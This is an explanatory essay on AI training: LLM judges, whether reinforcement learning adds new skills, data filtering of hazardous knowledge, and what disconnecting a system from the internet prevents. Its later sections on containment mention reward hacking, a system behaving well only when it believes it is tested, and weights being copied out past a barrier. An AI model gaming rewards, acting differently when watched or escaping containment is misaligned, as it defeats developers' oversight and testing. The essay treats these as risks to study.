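Albert's rules were either right or wrong, but many tasks depend on human judgement. Language models can act as judges, as some did in K2's training. In one favourable test, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked 50 people with advanced training to compare research reports written by AI systems. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs of reports. This is a small sample, and the uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

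Raw agreement can be misleading, because two judges who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model and a person agree on 70% of answers and chance would give 50%, then κ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model judges in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge.

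A judge can also be consistent but wrong. In the same study, two judges in commercial use gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, yet strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Such a judge might favour whichever answer comes first. Repeating the question with the answers in the same order would not reveal this, but swapping them would.

*EuroExec* (2026) found that, on decisions facing European executives, a model judge's scores correlated better with people's scores than people's scores did with one another. But the judge rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, which the paper says partly explains the strong correlation. The judge also failed to reproduce the variety of human opinions, a serious problem when reasonable people want different things.

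Medical specialists and model judges differed more. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), both compared AI systems' answers to doctors' questions. They generally agreed on which system was best but ranked the others differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a panel combining several models, it was close to zero.

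Written rules work better when people can say in advance what counts as a good answer. *BenGER* (2026) tested model judges on answers to German legal problems and found that they agreed most closely with people on points that had structured criteria. It also calculated whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, which required a score of at least 0.5. Against one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on answers written by people but 0.00 on answers written by language models.

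That failure matters for a disconnected system that trains on its own attempts, because its judge has to grade model-written answers. A judge that does well on human-written answers may not do as well on these. Training could then reinforce the judge's mistakes, much as the agents that practise with simulated customers may learn to please unrealistically patient people.

Comparing several LLM judges can expose inconsistent ones, but it can't establish whether any of them is correct, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach. The study recommends comparing the judges with a human expert on a small sample, but notes that the expert may be wrong too. A developer could do this before disconnecting a system and store the results, though the check would become less reliable as the system's answers grew less like those in the sample.

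Information about personal preferences has to come from the person concerned, not an expert. A model might guess from the records of similar patients whether someone would accept severe side effects for a few more months of life. A written rule could require the model to respect the patient's decision, but the patient would still have to make it.

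## How does the training setup limit what is learned from the same data?

Models trained on the same data can end up with different skills. For example, the hospital robot learned a faster route when it was trained to maximise reward than when it was trained to imitate the same recordings. The only difference was the objective, the quantity that training is set up to maximise or minimise. What a model learns also depends on its size, the feedback it gets, the solutions it happens to try, the amount of computation, and whether its weights can change after release.

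### Objective and feedback

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is right. Suppose half the forum posts about a puzzle give the correct answer and half give the same wrong one. A model that predicts these posts as well as possible gives each answer a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning with a verifier, on the same puzzle and from the same starting model, would push the probability of the correct answer towards 100%.

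The form of the feedback also limits what a model learns. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit about each attempt and doesn't show which step was wrong. A stored solution of 500 tokens gives the model a target at every token, but someone has to write it first.

### Solutions that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes tries. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, its chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000, or about 0.1%. In one of the K2 Team's groups of 32 attempts, the chance is about 0.003%, so the team would almost always have to discard the group.

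AlphaZero could start from random play because every game of chess ends in a result that the rules can score. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a language model with random weights, by contrast, would almost never earn a reward, because it can write vastly more texts than there are moves in a board game. Pre-training makes sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps the model close to the kinds of solution it has already learned, because attempts that stray far from them are mostly nonsense and score badly.

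Practice on easier problems can overcome this limit. Suppose a long problem has five steps and a model has an independent 10% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on short problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it will solve the long problem 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even though training never reinforced a complete solution to it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new skills from simpler ones in this way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, in which developers choose the order of the problems. Both approaches need a person or program to supply problems that exercise the steps the model usually gets wrong.

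### Measuring what a model can reach

Much of the evidence in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, pass@k at k = 256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. At p = 0.01%, it is about 2.5%. Since p is unknown, researchers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in four attempts, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

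Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt (pass@1) while lowering the share it solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k for large k). In a hypothetical case, a model gets better at an easy problem but can no longer solve a hard one that it occasionally solved before.

| Model | Success per attempt, easy problem | Success per attempt, hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
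|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. They compared base models (models before reinforcement learning) with their trained versions. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 mathematics problems. The new problems in the table are 821 others from the same collection.

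| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The last 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 fell by 4.4.

On a 30-question mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. After training, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model missed, but missed four that the base model solved.

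Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes in mathematics. The verifier checks only the final answer, so some guesses could pass. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest competition problems that each model had solved. They found valid reasoning in five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. Guessing doesn't explain the result in programming either, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

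By contrast, the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, scored well above its base model for every k. A system without internet access could get the same benefit from a stronger model's stored solutions, but not from its own attempts alone.

### The reply from longer training

ProRL's developers, who trained their 2025 model with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, argued that earlier models had not been trained for long enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind discussed here) offers a compromise in which training has two stages. The model first concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, and later begins to explore, which can expand that range.

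In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested whether the crossings in such comparisons could be due to chance. Among nine published models, only one crossing narrowly met his standard for statistical significance, and none did after he corrected for the number of tests. The crossings could still be real, because with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, his test had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one ProRL appeared to have.

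Yang also found that limits on answer length can create or hide a crossing, because base models tend to write longer answers and the verifier marks unfinished answers as wrong. When answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, the base model for DeepScaleR, another trained model, ran out of space in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. The two never crossed at that limit, but they did at about 32,000 tokens, and the result was statistically sound.

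For a cleaner test, Yang used the longer limit and 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Weights (billions) | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Crossing supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
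| Skywork-OR1 | 7 | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

ProRL fell behind despite its long training, so more training doesn't reliably remove the crossing. But the two larger models had no crossing, so it isn't inevitable. Their size may not be the reason, since they were also trained differently.

The loss came from a few problems. Before training, ProRL's base model solved two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. Afterwards, ProRL solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Reinforcement learning helped with hard problems on average, but the models stopped solving 2% to 3% of problems altogether and settled on one wrong answer to each. They still failed most of these when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from.

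Yang also trained several copies of a small model. The four that used reinforcement learning fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. The copy fine-tuned on stored solutions stayed ahead throughout.

### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. If a model's true success rate on a training problem is 1/8, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so lower its pass@256 on other problems. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

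Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. The verifier gave wrong answers a score of −1, so training could make those answers less likely even when no attempt succeeded. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable. Some of the newly solvable problems may already have been within the base model's reach, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

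Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, claims to settle the question with a theorem. He treats a model as a mixture of strategies and describes training as

w_j ∝ w₀_j · e^(τ·f_j),

where w₀_j is the original probability of using strategy j, w_j is the new one, f_j is the strategy's average success rate, and τ is the amount of training. The probabilities must add up to one, so favouring one strategy leaves less for the others.

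Suppose that eight of ten problems can be solved only with algebra and the other two only with a diagram, and that the right strategy always works. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 (average success rate on a single attempt) of 50%. If training raises its use of algebra to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, but success on the diagram problems falls from 50% to 10%. Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

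The proof is less decisive than Liu suggests. In his model, training changes how often the AI system uses each strategy, but can't add a strategy or improve how the system carries one out. The other side says training can do both. The theorem also doesn't apply if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Recent experiments have had mixed results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a model with 14 billion weights by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent for tasks with many steps, and the agent's better result from two attempts beat the base model's best from sixteen. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a crossing, where the base model overtakes the trained one. Yang's two certified crossings could have occurred anywhere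 from about 11 to 63 attempts.

Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that were linked to reasoning and appeared only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which output a model chose but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be right, because they concern different parts of a model's behaviour.

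A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. This seems the most reasonable view. Reinforcement learning can make a language model reliable at a task it used to solve only rarely, and it can probably combine simple skills into new ones. There is little evidence that it can teach a model a skill if the model never succeeds at it and lacks the simpler skills it requires.

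### Getting more from a fixed library

More computation can also help a model learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this with only 200 million tokens of web text, measuring the model's average prediction loss on text it hadn't trained on.

Training on the same text more times helped at first, but after too many repetitions the model overfitted, meaning it kept improving on the training text while getting worse on new text. Using a larger model didn't help either, as one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

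Stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models needed 3.2. At their learning rate of 0.001, this shrinks each weight by 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. Larger models then did better, and the penalty followed the curve

L = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43,

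where N is the number of weights in billions. It gives about 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Training several models and combining their predictions worked better. Each model started from different random weights and saw the text in a different order, so each learned somewhat different patterns. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Using more models and better settings lowered the predicted limit to 3.27, and making each model larger lowered it further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination.

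Running many models takes a lot of computing power, but a single 300-million-weight model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the improvement. In a separate test on mathematical text, the combined method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

These results are encouraging for a system that has a fixed library and plenty of computation. But the limits are estimated from curves fitted to a few small models, and nobody can train an infinite number of models to check them. Needing a fifth of the data also doesn't help a system learn a fact that the library leaves out. The quality of the text can matter as much as the training method, as talkie's developers found with different transcriptions of the same books.

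Children can learn a language from far less text. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers compete to train the best model on an amount of language that a child could realistically encounter. The two standard tracks allow fewer than 100 million and fewer than 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The largest K2 model was pre-trained on about 150,000 tokens for every word in the larger limit. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that the standard tracks test mainly grammar, so a good score wouldn't mean that a model had learned as much as a child. Children also see and touch the things that people talk about and get answers to their questions, none of which counts towards the word limit.

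### Why deployed models don't keep what they meet

A model may learn efficiently during training and learn nothing lasting afterwards. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler writes that we call a child intelligent for being able to learn and an expert intelligent for being competent. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems. This separation between learning and competence is normal in AI, because each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software.

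Fixed weights let developers test a model once and expect the same model to reach every user. If the weights changed with every conversation, one user could teach the model something false or private that later appeared in another user's answers. Drexler also thinks a system that doesn't change is easier to control. He recommends collecting experience from many copies, training a new version centrally, and testing it before release. An isolated site could take part without live access if somebody carried its records out on a drive and brought the new weights back.

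Updating the weights also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older skills. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with a penalty of (w − 1)² on task A and (w − 3)² on task B. Training on A sets w to 1. Training only on B then moves it to 3 and raises the penalty on A from 0 to 4. Training on both together gives w = 2 and a penalty of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights, which can usually be set to suit both tasks, but training does not favor such a setting if the new data contain nothing about A.

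The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, which a disconnected system can do if it keeps its training data. Other methods limit which weights change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues updated only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts. Their model learned the facts about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a model that wrote its own study notes on a passage and then trained on them. It could then answer more questions about the passage without seeing it, but repeated updates made it worse on earlier passages. Both methods work without the internet, but neither has yet shown that a model can keep learning for years without losing old skills.

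### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for continual learning in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think AI systems will run out of useful things to learn from human data and should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Yue and colleagues suggest something similar to overcome the limits they found, because a model that acts repeatedly in an environment can revise its approach after each response.

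| What Silver and Sutton propose | What it requires | Does it need live internet access? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning over months or years instead of in separate conversations | Lasting memory or weights that can change | No |
| Acting in an environment and observing it directly | Sensors and controls, or software to use | Only if the environment is online |
| Rewards based on measured results instead of people's opinions of an answer | Measurements taken after the system acts | Only if the results appear online |
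| Planning and reasoning in ways not copied from people | Computation, and results to test the reasoning against | No |

A greenhouse controller without internet access could do all four. It could vary the light and water, measure how the plants grow, and update its weights after each crop. An assistant that learns to negotiate with online sellers would need internet access, because the sellers' replies are its feedback.

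## Does removing data from training keep a skill out of reach?

If a model learns from its training text, removing the text that contains certain knowledge should keep the model from learning it. Developers already use this technique, called pre-training data filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model mentions filtering out harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Companies disclose few details, so the best evidence comes from experiments that compare a model trained on all the text with one trained on the filtered text.

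### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strict version deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8.4% of documents from the main part of pre-training and 9.4% from a shorter final part. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final part and kept those it classed as harmless, which reduced the deletions there to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

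The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the shortened test and no better than chance on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities.

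An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They took replacements from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Anthropic describes the models only as medium-sized. Accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The share of above-chance performance that remained was

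(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67,

so the filter removed about a third of it. The filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code. But the unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. On test documents written by a language model, the best classifier was a large language model given written rules about what counts as harmful. Yet when the researchers added such a classifier as a second check on their filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that the test documents differed too much from real web pages.

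### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents. Suppose a politician's biography includes one sentence about the drug that cured her infection. A document filter has to keep or delete the entire biography, while a token filter can replace only the medical words with a placeholder.

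The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. When it answered people's health questions in its own words, it was correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model of the same size. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

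*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. For viral proteins, going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered models' correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. However, about three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in filling in viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, so a good average result can hide knowledge that filtering barely affects.

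Developers can also confine knowledge to a removable part of the network instead of deleting text from the training data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that gives each sensitive subject its own group of extra neurons. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology group changes, and deleting that group removes most of what the model learned about virology. With four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, the method worked about as well as filtering at every size, and the gap between models with a subject and models without it widened as models grew. These tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks.

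All these models are small by 2026 standards. The largest K2 model has about 54 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger models that learn more efficiently will need more extensive filtering. Such models might lose more skill from a thorough filter, but they might also learn more from any data it misses.

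A filter is much more likely to remove every trace of a rare fact than of a common one. This is true, for example, if it catches 99% of the documents that state a fact and its mistakes are independent.

| Documents that state the fact | Average number missed | Chance that it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

A few documents that filtering misses may not be enough to teach a model a fact, but if many of them teach the same skill, the model can still learn it. Rathi and Radford point out that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

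### How easily the knowledge comes back

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but a person or a search tool can still put them into the input. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions made from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the input included the relevant abstract, so they could still read a scientific text and apply it. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of text on the unwanted subject, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. None of the safeguards worked against further training combined with supplied text.

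Someone with a copy of the weights can also train the model on the missing subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted such training on up to about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the training would take little computation and expect suitable text to be harder to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues restored the protein models' lost performance with a modest amount of computation, though larger models needed more.

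In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns companies against treating data filtering as a complete solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models become more capable. A system without internet access can't retrieve the missing text online, but it can still use a copy that someone has left in its stored library.

### Facts inferred from scattered hints

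A model may also learn a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. A model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

The distances contain enough information because each one narrows down the location. If a city is about 340 kilometres from London, it lies somewhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 880 kilometres from Berlin, only two points remain, Paris and a spot in the North Sea. A filter for documents linking the code number to the name "Paris" would have missed every distance, because none of them reveals the answer alone.

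In another experiment, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could determine whether the coin was biased. But Treutlein and colleagues found this kind of inference unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns. The training data made the task easier by repeating many clues about the same unknown. In an ordinary collection of web pages, the clues to a missing fact might be thousands of documents apart and mixed with errors.

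*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether models can in practice develop dangerous abilities from harmless documents that pass a filter. The chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that models of the size tested didn't reconstruct much of what the filter removed. Larger models might reconstruct more, particularly if they can write out their reasoning and combine clues step by step. Removing a whole subject is safer than removing one sentence about it, because it also removes many of the clues.

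### What leaks into history-limited models

Vintage models are also a useful test of filtering, because an outsider can check for leaks by asking them about events after the cutoff. The model from *A Language Model from 1913* has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on historical text that was meant to end in 1913. When teaching it to follow instructions, the researchers tried to keep modern ideas out by accepting only answers made from words in an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

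Some knowledge of later events still got into the model. One version gave correct information beyond what the question contained for 0.6% of 1,168 events after 1913, compared with 20.3% of earlier events. The 0.6% may understate the leakage, because the model also did poorly on events from its own period, and a model with better recall of those might also recall more of the later ones.

The researchers traced some leaks to series that began before 1913 and continued afterwards. The library catalogue sometimes dated a whole series by its first volume, so the filter let later volumes through. The model could state that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, probably because of a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

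In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted to train a model only on books written before 1840, a harder task because collections of old Chinese books often lack dates. The first version used a program that dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644, but it included some material from as late as the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model a list of reign names up to the one in use in 1840, the model continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

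For the second version, a language model classified the books by their titles, categories and opening lines, and further rules removed suspicious books and paragraphs. Liu then tested the new vintage model on a history of China compiled between 1914 and 1927. Liu divided the average number of bits the model needed per character by the number a modern model needed for the same passages. A higher ratio means the vintage model predicted the passages less well relative to the modern one.

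| Decade of the events | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 1770s | 0.88 |
| 1790s | 0.95 |
| 1820s | 1.04 |
| 1830s | 1.10 |
| 1840s | 1.20 |
| 1850s | 1.31 |

The ratio rises gradually, starting well before 1840. Much of the collection's recent history came from official court records, and the records for the reign that began in 1821 were not compiled until 1856. A filter based on when a book was written therefore also removed information about earlier events. When Liu added later court records to a smaller model's training data, its predictions improved from the 1820s onwards and hardly changed for earlier decades.

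Some modern text remained in the collection. One medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924, and at least four whole books appeared to have been written after 1840. Liu found these by searching the collection, and the tests on the finished model would not have revealed them. A developer therefore can't conclude from a model's apparent ignorance that its training text is clean. Excluding text still works better than asking a modern model to pretend it is living in the past. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that asking a model to pretend doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

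### Hiding the modern world altogether

Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, which lists posts on isolating powerful AI systems, includes two older proposals that would remove far more than a single subject from training. One of them, *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* by Alexandre Variengien and two co-authors, proposes training on text in Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia. Such text contains nothing about computers, modern weapons or the people who built the system, so a model trained on it would have little information to use if it tried to exploit them.

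One objection is that there isn't enough text. Even English-language vintage models such as talkie are short of text, and much less Sumerian survives. Developers could have a modern model write more, but that text might contain modern ideas. A model that knew only ancient Mesopotamia would also be of little use for modern work. To design a medicine, it would need to learn chemistry and biology, so the developers would have to add back much of what they had left out.

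Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes raising AI systems in simulated worlds, without knowledge of the real one. The systems wouldn't know they were in a simulation, so developers could observe how the systems treat one another before trusting any design in the real world. This might reveal a system that behaves well only when it believes people are testing it.

Good behaviour in the simulation might not carry over to the real world, however. A system that has never heard of computers can't show how it would behave after learning that it runs on one and that people can switch it off. Its developers would have to tell it about the real world before it could do most useful work, and that knowledge might change its plans. A capable system might also suspect that its world is artificial, for example because of repeated errors in the simulated physics. A simulation rich enough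 to teach general intelligence would be expensive to build, and its designers would have to check everything in it for clues about the outside world.

### Which knowledge filtering can remove

Filtering works best on specific facts that appear in few documents and are hard to work out from anything else, such as the exact result of an unusual laboratory measurement. If a filter removes the paper that reports the measurement and the few pages that discuss it, a model has no reliable way to recover the result.

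Behaviour is harder to remove than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that filtering seems to limit harmful abilities better when developers remove a broad domain of knowledge than when they target a narrower behaviour.

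General reasoning is probably the hardest skill to remove, because almost every kind of text helps teach it. A developer who deleted every logic textbook would still leave arguments in court judgments, calculations in recipes and explanations in computer manuals. Removing all of these too would make the model useless for most work. Even then, the self-play experiments by Cowsik and colleagues suggest that a model could learn some general patterns from computation alone.

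Many dangerous skills combine specific facts with general ability. A filter could remove the published description of a flaw in a program, but a good programmer might find the same flaw by reading the code. Training a model to repair software also teaches it much of what it needs to find such flaws. Anthropic warns that some sensitive abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

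## What does disconnecting a system prevent, and what does it leave?

Disconnecting a model from the internet affects its learning and its actions differently. A common reassurance confuses the two by claiming that a system without internet access can't learn anything dangerous and so can't do any harm. Disconnection may also look like a good substitute for filtering when a developer can't remove a dangerous skill from the model's training data.

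Disconnecting an AI system from the internet doesn't generally stop it from learning. A trained language model's weights already hold what it learned from trillions of tokens of text, and it can learn more from a stored library or through self-play. It misses only the information that nobody brings to it. Disconnection does more to limit the system's actions, since it can't send a message or run a command on somebody else's computer without a connection. But people may act on its answers, and the barrier around it may have gaps that its builders don't know about.

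| | Effect of disconnection | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up new information | Stops it | Somebody can bring in files |
| Acting directly on outside systems | Stops it | The barrier may have a gap |
| Copying the weights out | Makes it harder | Somebody can carry them out on a drive |
| Using knowledge already in the weights | None | The system can recall facts and combine them |
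| Learning more on local machines | None | The system can practise if it has training software and enough computing power |
| The system's aims | None | Training may have produced aims that the developers didn't intend |
| Effects of the system's outputs | None | People may follow advice or run programs that they don't fully understand |

How well disconnection prevents a model from being copied depends on how data can leave the system. The largest K2 model takes up 758 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the only output were text that a person reads at 250 words (about 1,500 bytes) a minute, copying the model out would take about 960 years. Bad advice or a short harmful program would still get out in a few minutes.

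### A month in a locked room

Suppose a company installs a language model with 7 billion weights on a server that has no network connection. The server also holds Python, software for reinforcement learning and a library of open-source programs. The company lets the model run code and start its own training.

As in Absolute Zero, the model writes programming exercises, attempts each one eight times, and trains on the attempts after Python scores them. With made-up figures of 2,000 tokens per attempt and 1,000 tokens generated per second, each exercise takes 16 seconds. That makes 5,400 exercises a day and 162,000 in 30 days, ignoring the time needed to update the weights. The 30-day total is almost three times the 57,000 collected problems used to train Open-Reasoner-Zero.

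By the end of the month, the model would probably be better at programming. If the exercises included repairing faults in the stored programs, it would probably also be better at finding security flaws, including unpublished ones. That skill can be dangerous, and the model could acquire it without live access. It still wouldn't know about a program released last week, and it couldn't check whether a particular company's server had a flaw. Its progress in biology would stop sooner, because Python can't score a laboratory experiment that nobody has run.

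Practice can also teach the model bad habits. If a test accepts a program that only prints the expected answer, training will reinforce that trick, an example of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend). The habit would then be in the weights and would remain if someone copied them to a connected machine.

The company could prevent the month of learning without disconnecting the system, by removing the training software or stopping the model from changing the file that holds its weights. Internet access and permission to train are separate settings, so turning off one doesn't turn off the other.

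### Blocking information in both directions

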